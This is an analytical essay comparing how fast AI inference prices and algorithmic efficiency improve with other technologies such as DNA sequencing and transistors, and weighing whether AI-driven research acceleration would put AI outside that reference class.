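Different measures of the same component can follow different trends. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, but manufacturers kept adding transistors by putting several cores on each chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber added newer processors to the data on calculations per dollar and found that the exponential trend had continued.

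However, replacements do not always arrive in time. Building heights went 46 years without a sustained advance, and the record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, went 27 years. A forecaster who expects computing to keep its historical pace is also assuming that engineers will keep finding replacements, and a price series for one component gives little evidence of whether they will.

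## How AI progress compares, and what the comparison cannot show

The Performance Curve Database has no series for AI. The nearest equivalent to a unit cost is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If one model scores 60% for $10 and a later one does so for $2, the price of that score has fallen by 80%.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast such prices fall. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run. The researchers therefore took the lowest token prices from archived copies of a comparison site, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark.

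For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time

with the score converted to log odds. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in log price at a constant score, so −*c* is an improvement rate. Their main sample kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on practice problems for a mathematics competition. They fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and its 90% interval includes rising prices. The researchers summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, an improvement rate of 1.6 to 2.3.

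To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper uses open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper finds that prices fell about 3-fold each year, a rate of 1.1.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist, since training by trial and error mainly helps models make use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. Both can be right, because buyers who always want the best model pay more each year even as last year's performance becomes much cheaper.

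Other estimates of the price fall are higher. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. They compared prices per token, which doesn't account for the growing number of tokens models use. The steepest falls came in the last year of their data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate by Emberson and Roodman of 13-fold a year, averaged over reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks.

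Robi Rahman of Epoch AI put the progress of AI chips at about 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, a rate of 0.36. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats it as a 1.3-fold gain in performance per dollar, a rate of 0.26. Either way, AI chips are improving more slowly than transistors or DRAM did in the database.

### AI beside the fastest technologies

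| Measure | Yearly fall | Improvement rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score, Epoch AI | 9- to 900-fold | 2.2 to 6.8 | 2023–2025 |
| Price of a fixed score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 | 2024–2025 |
| The same, algorithms only | 3-fold | 1.1 | 2024–2025 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 2012–2023 |
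| DNA sequencing | 2.3-fold | 0.84 | 13 years |
| Hard disks | 1.8-fold | 0.58 | 20 years |
| Transistors | 1.6-fold | 0.50 | 38 years |
| AI chips | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 0.26 to 0.36 | recent years |

The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen two to three times as fast, in log terms, as the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the database. But the comparison depends heavily on the unit. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked the price of tokens without holding performance constant and found that it halves every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These annual log rates of decline, 0.63 and 0.45, are about the same as those for hard disks and DRAM.

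The training figure covers the longest period of any AI estimate in the table. It comes from a study of 231 language models, which Tadepalli cites along with a similar rate of 0.92 for image recognition. He also cites a much lower estimate from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains depended on scale, and that the rest amounted to only a 2.6-fold improvement over 2012–2023, or 0.09 a year. Algorithms may therefore have improved at a rate of about 1 a year for developers who kept building larger models, and hardly at all for those who didn't.

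DNA sequencing is the closest match in speed, but its cost decline later slowed sharply. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, as laboratories adopted machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. That is a rate of 1.7, within Gundlach and colleagues' range for AI. At that rate, the cost would have fallen more than ten-million-fold over the next ten years, but it fell only about 14-fold.

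The database's genome sequencing series ends around 2013, when sequencing a genome cost about $5,000. The cost dropped to about $1,200 by late 2015, then took until 2022 to reach about $500. The rate of decline from late 2015 to 2022 was 0.13, about the same as for polyester fibre. Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, started in late 2013, would have predicted a 1,300-fold fall by 2022, but the cost fell only tenfold. The model's 95% range would have included this result, but only because it ran from a 3.5-fold rise to a more than five-million-fold fall.

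### Would an AI price series qualify for the database?

The AI data would not qualify for the 2013 test, which required ten years of data. Gundlach and colleagues have 19 months, and Epoch AI's series runs from April 2023 to March 2025. Farmer and Lafond accepted shorter records, but even they made no forecast in their main test from fewer than five yearly changes.

A benchmark score is also a doubtful functional unit, because the same score on the same questions may become a less reliable guide to other work if developers tune cheap models for that kind of question. Choosing the cheapest model at each score makes this worse, because it favours models that do unusually well on the test for their price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly price fall on GPQA Diamond shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. For open-weight models alone it shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold,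 which is less than the gain from hardware, so better algorithms would explain none of the fall. They prefer the narrower sample because sensible buyers pick the cheapest model that does the job. But the database's cost series mostly follow whole industries, so the broader sample is closer to its method.

Even within one benchmark, the rate of price decline depends on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, or rates of 3.4 and 0.5. High scores are newer, so their prices may still be in an early phase of rapid decline that has already ended for low scores. The database rarely has good records of other technologies' first years on the market, so it would mostly miss such a phase.

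Prices also include profit margins. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. When an open model first matches a closed one, the price of that score can therefore fall tenfold without anyone finding a cheaper way to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on the mathematics problems fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but 4.7-fold among open ones. If the fall among open models reflects the technical trend, more than a third of the overall fall, in log terms, had other causes. The database's price series have the same weakness, but margins matter less over 30 years than over two.

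### How wide should the range be?

In the database, technologies that improve faster have more volatile costs. Extending Farmer and Lafond's line relating the two to improvement rates of 1.6 to 2.3 gives a volatility of 1.2 to 1.8. At a volatility of 1.2, an ordinary good or bad year would move the price away from its trend by a factor of more than three.

Suppose a forecaster has two yearly changes, with a rate of 1.6 and a volatility of 1.24, and uses the same correction for correlated shocks as in the DRAM example. The central three-year forecast is a fall of about 120-fold. The 95% range runs from a 20-fold rise to a 300,000-fold fall, which is too wide to be useful.

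Such an extrapolation is unsafe because the line was fitted to rates no higher than 0.84, and transistors were much steadier than it predicts. AI prices might be steadier too, but two years of data is too little to tell. Even with the volatility of DNA sequencing, 0.83, the forecast ranges from a 1.6-fold rise to a 23,000-fold fall. A narrow forecast for AI prices would need evidence other than past prices, such as knowledge of what developers are about to release.

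Long forecasts need even more caution. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of computation for a fixed task fell 4-fold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They present this as what would happen if the trend continued, and they mention reasons why it might not. They assume a rate of 1.4 for a decade, but no technology in the database averaged more than 0.84 over its whole record.

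### Costs can fall smoothly while capabilities jump

The database is useful for judging how long a cost trend may last and how large the forecast error could be. Forecasters can't use it to predict when a new capability will appear, because a score has no price until a model reaches it. Cost records also don't show how a cheaper technology will change jobs or politics.

They are also a poor guide to sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for jumps in the history of technology and measured each one by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. If a record of 600 units had been growing by 2 a year and a new machine reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

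The investigators looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, partly by asking other people for suggestions. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the trends. Many of these jumps were in trends too unclear to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

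AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because of how it chose its cases. The database has roughly the opposite bias. It favours established industries, so a forecaster who used only the database would probably expect too few jumps.

The choice of measure matters here too. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends for product features, such as a ship's size or a building's height, and in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Its two AI cases were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the image-recognition system AlexNet. Neither contained a jump of ten years, though AlexNet had only two years of earlier data for comparison.

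Steady improvement can also cause a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. The cost of an AI task could likewise fall smoothly for years and then pass the point where using an AI is cheaper than hiring a person.

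The AI Impacts counts are hard to apply to AI prices. When a price falls fivefold a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress is a sudden fall of about ten-million-fold, so even an enormous unexpected drop would not count as one.

### Does AI belong in the reference class?

The best reason to include AI in the reference class is that the same simple model described forecast errors for technologies as different as milk, PVC and DNA sequencing, and applying it to PVC required no knowledge of the chemistry. AI's longer records also look fairly ordinary apart from the speed of improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithmic efficiency as improving steadily for a decade, mostly through many small changes.

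The main reason to exclude AI from the reference class is that it may speed up its own research. If it does, its rate of improvement would not be constant, and forecasts based on past data would underestimate progress.

Recent evidence for such a speed-up comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the usual measure of success is loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models.

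Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This striking change is weaker evidence of self-acceleration than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. The acceleration also followed a slow period, in which pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years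 and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. That would produce the same acceleration without any help from AI.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of later training by trial and error. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, from the Swedish site Techkoll (2026), reports that METR sees a break in the trend for loss but not in two capability indices. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

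Capability measures had sped up earlier. Epoch AI found that three of four accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, both may have gained from the same new training method at different times.

A single break of this kind would not put AI outside the reference class. Computing speed had one around the Second World War, and DNA sequencing had one in 2008. Feedback is not new either. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and transistors still improved at a fairly steady rate. AI would be an exception if each improvement kept making the next one come faster.

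Tadepalli estimates whether that could happen with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. One of his conditions compares how fast AI becomes more efficient with how fast research effort grows. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and the growth of research staff at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. This ratio has the same form as Sahal's *m*/*g*, with research in place of production. If it is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the work that AI researchers can do on the same chips, which can drive the next doubling. If it is below 1, the process fades. With the low efficiency estimate of 0.09, the ratio would be 0.1.

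AI must also take over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says this figure is not the probability that a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research. This counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would quickly cancel out the gains, though he thinks such a shortage could appear later. The evidence makes continued acceleration a serious possibility but does not establish it.

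If Wright's law holds, prices could also fall faster without any self-improvement. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is price times quantity, so adding the rate at which prices fall to the log growth of revenue gives a rough growth rate for production. Revenue growth averaged 1.36 a year in log terms over 2024 and 2025. Prices fell at 1.61 a year, so production grew at about 2.97 a year, which gives a Wright exponent of 1.61/2.97, or 0.54.

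In 2026 revenue growth rose to 2.08. If the exponent stayed the same, the new improvement rate *m* would satisfy

*m* = 0.54 × (2.08 + *m*)

which gives about 2.5, or a 12-fold fall in price each year. Moore's law would predict the old 5-fold fall. The equal split from the wartime data would give about 8-fold. These figures are rough, because cumulative production takes time to catch up with a change in growth, and some of the extra revenue comes from better models, not more use of the same ones. As with any fit to Wright's law, a match with the 12-fold prediction would not prove that production caused the fall. But faster price declines in 2026 would not by themselves show that AI had begun to accelerate its own research, because an ordinary technology whose sales grew this fast could show them too.
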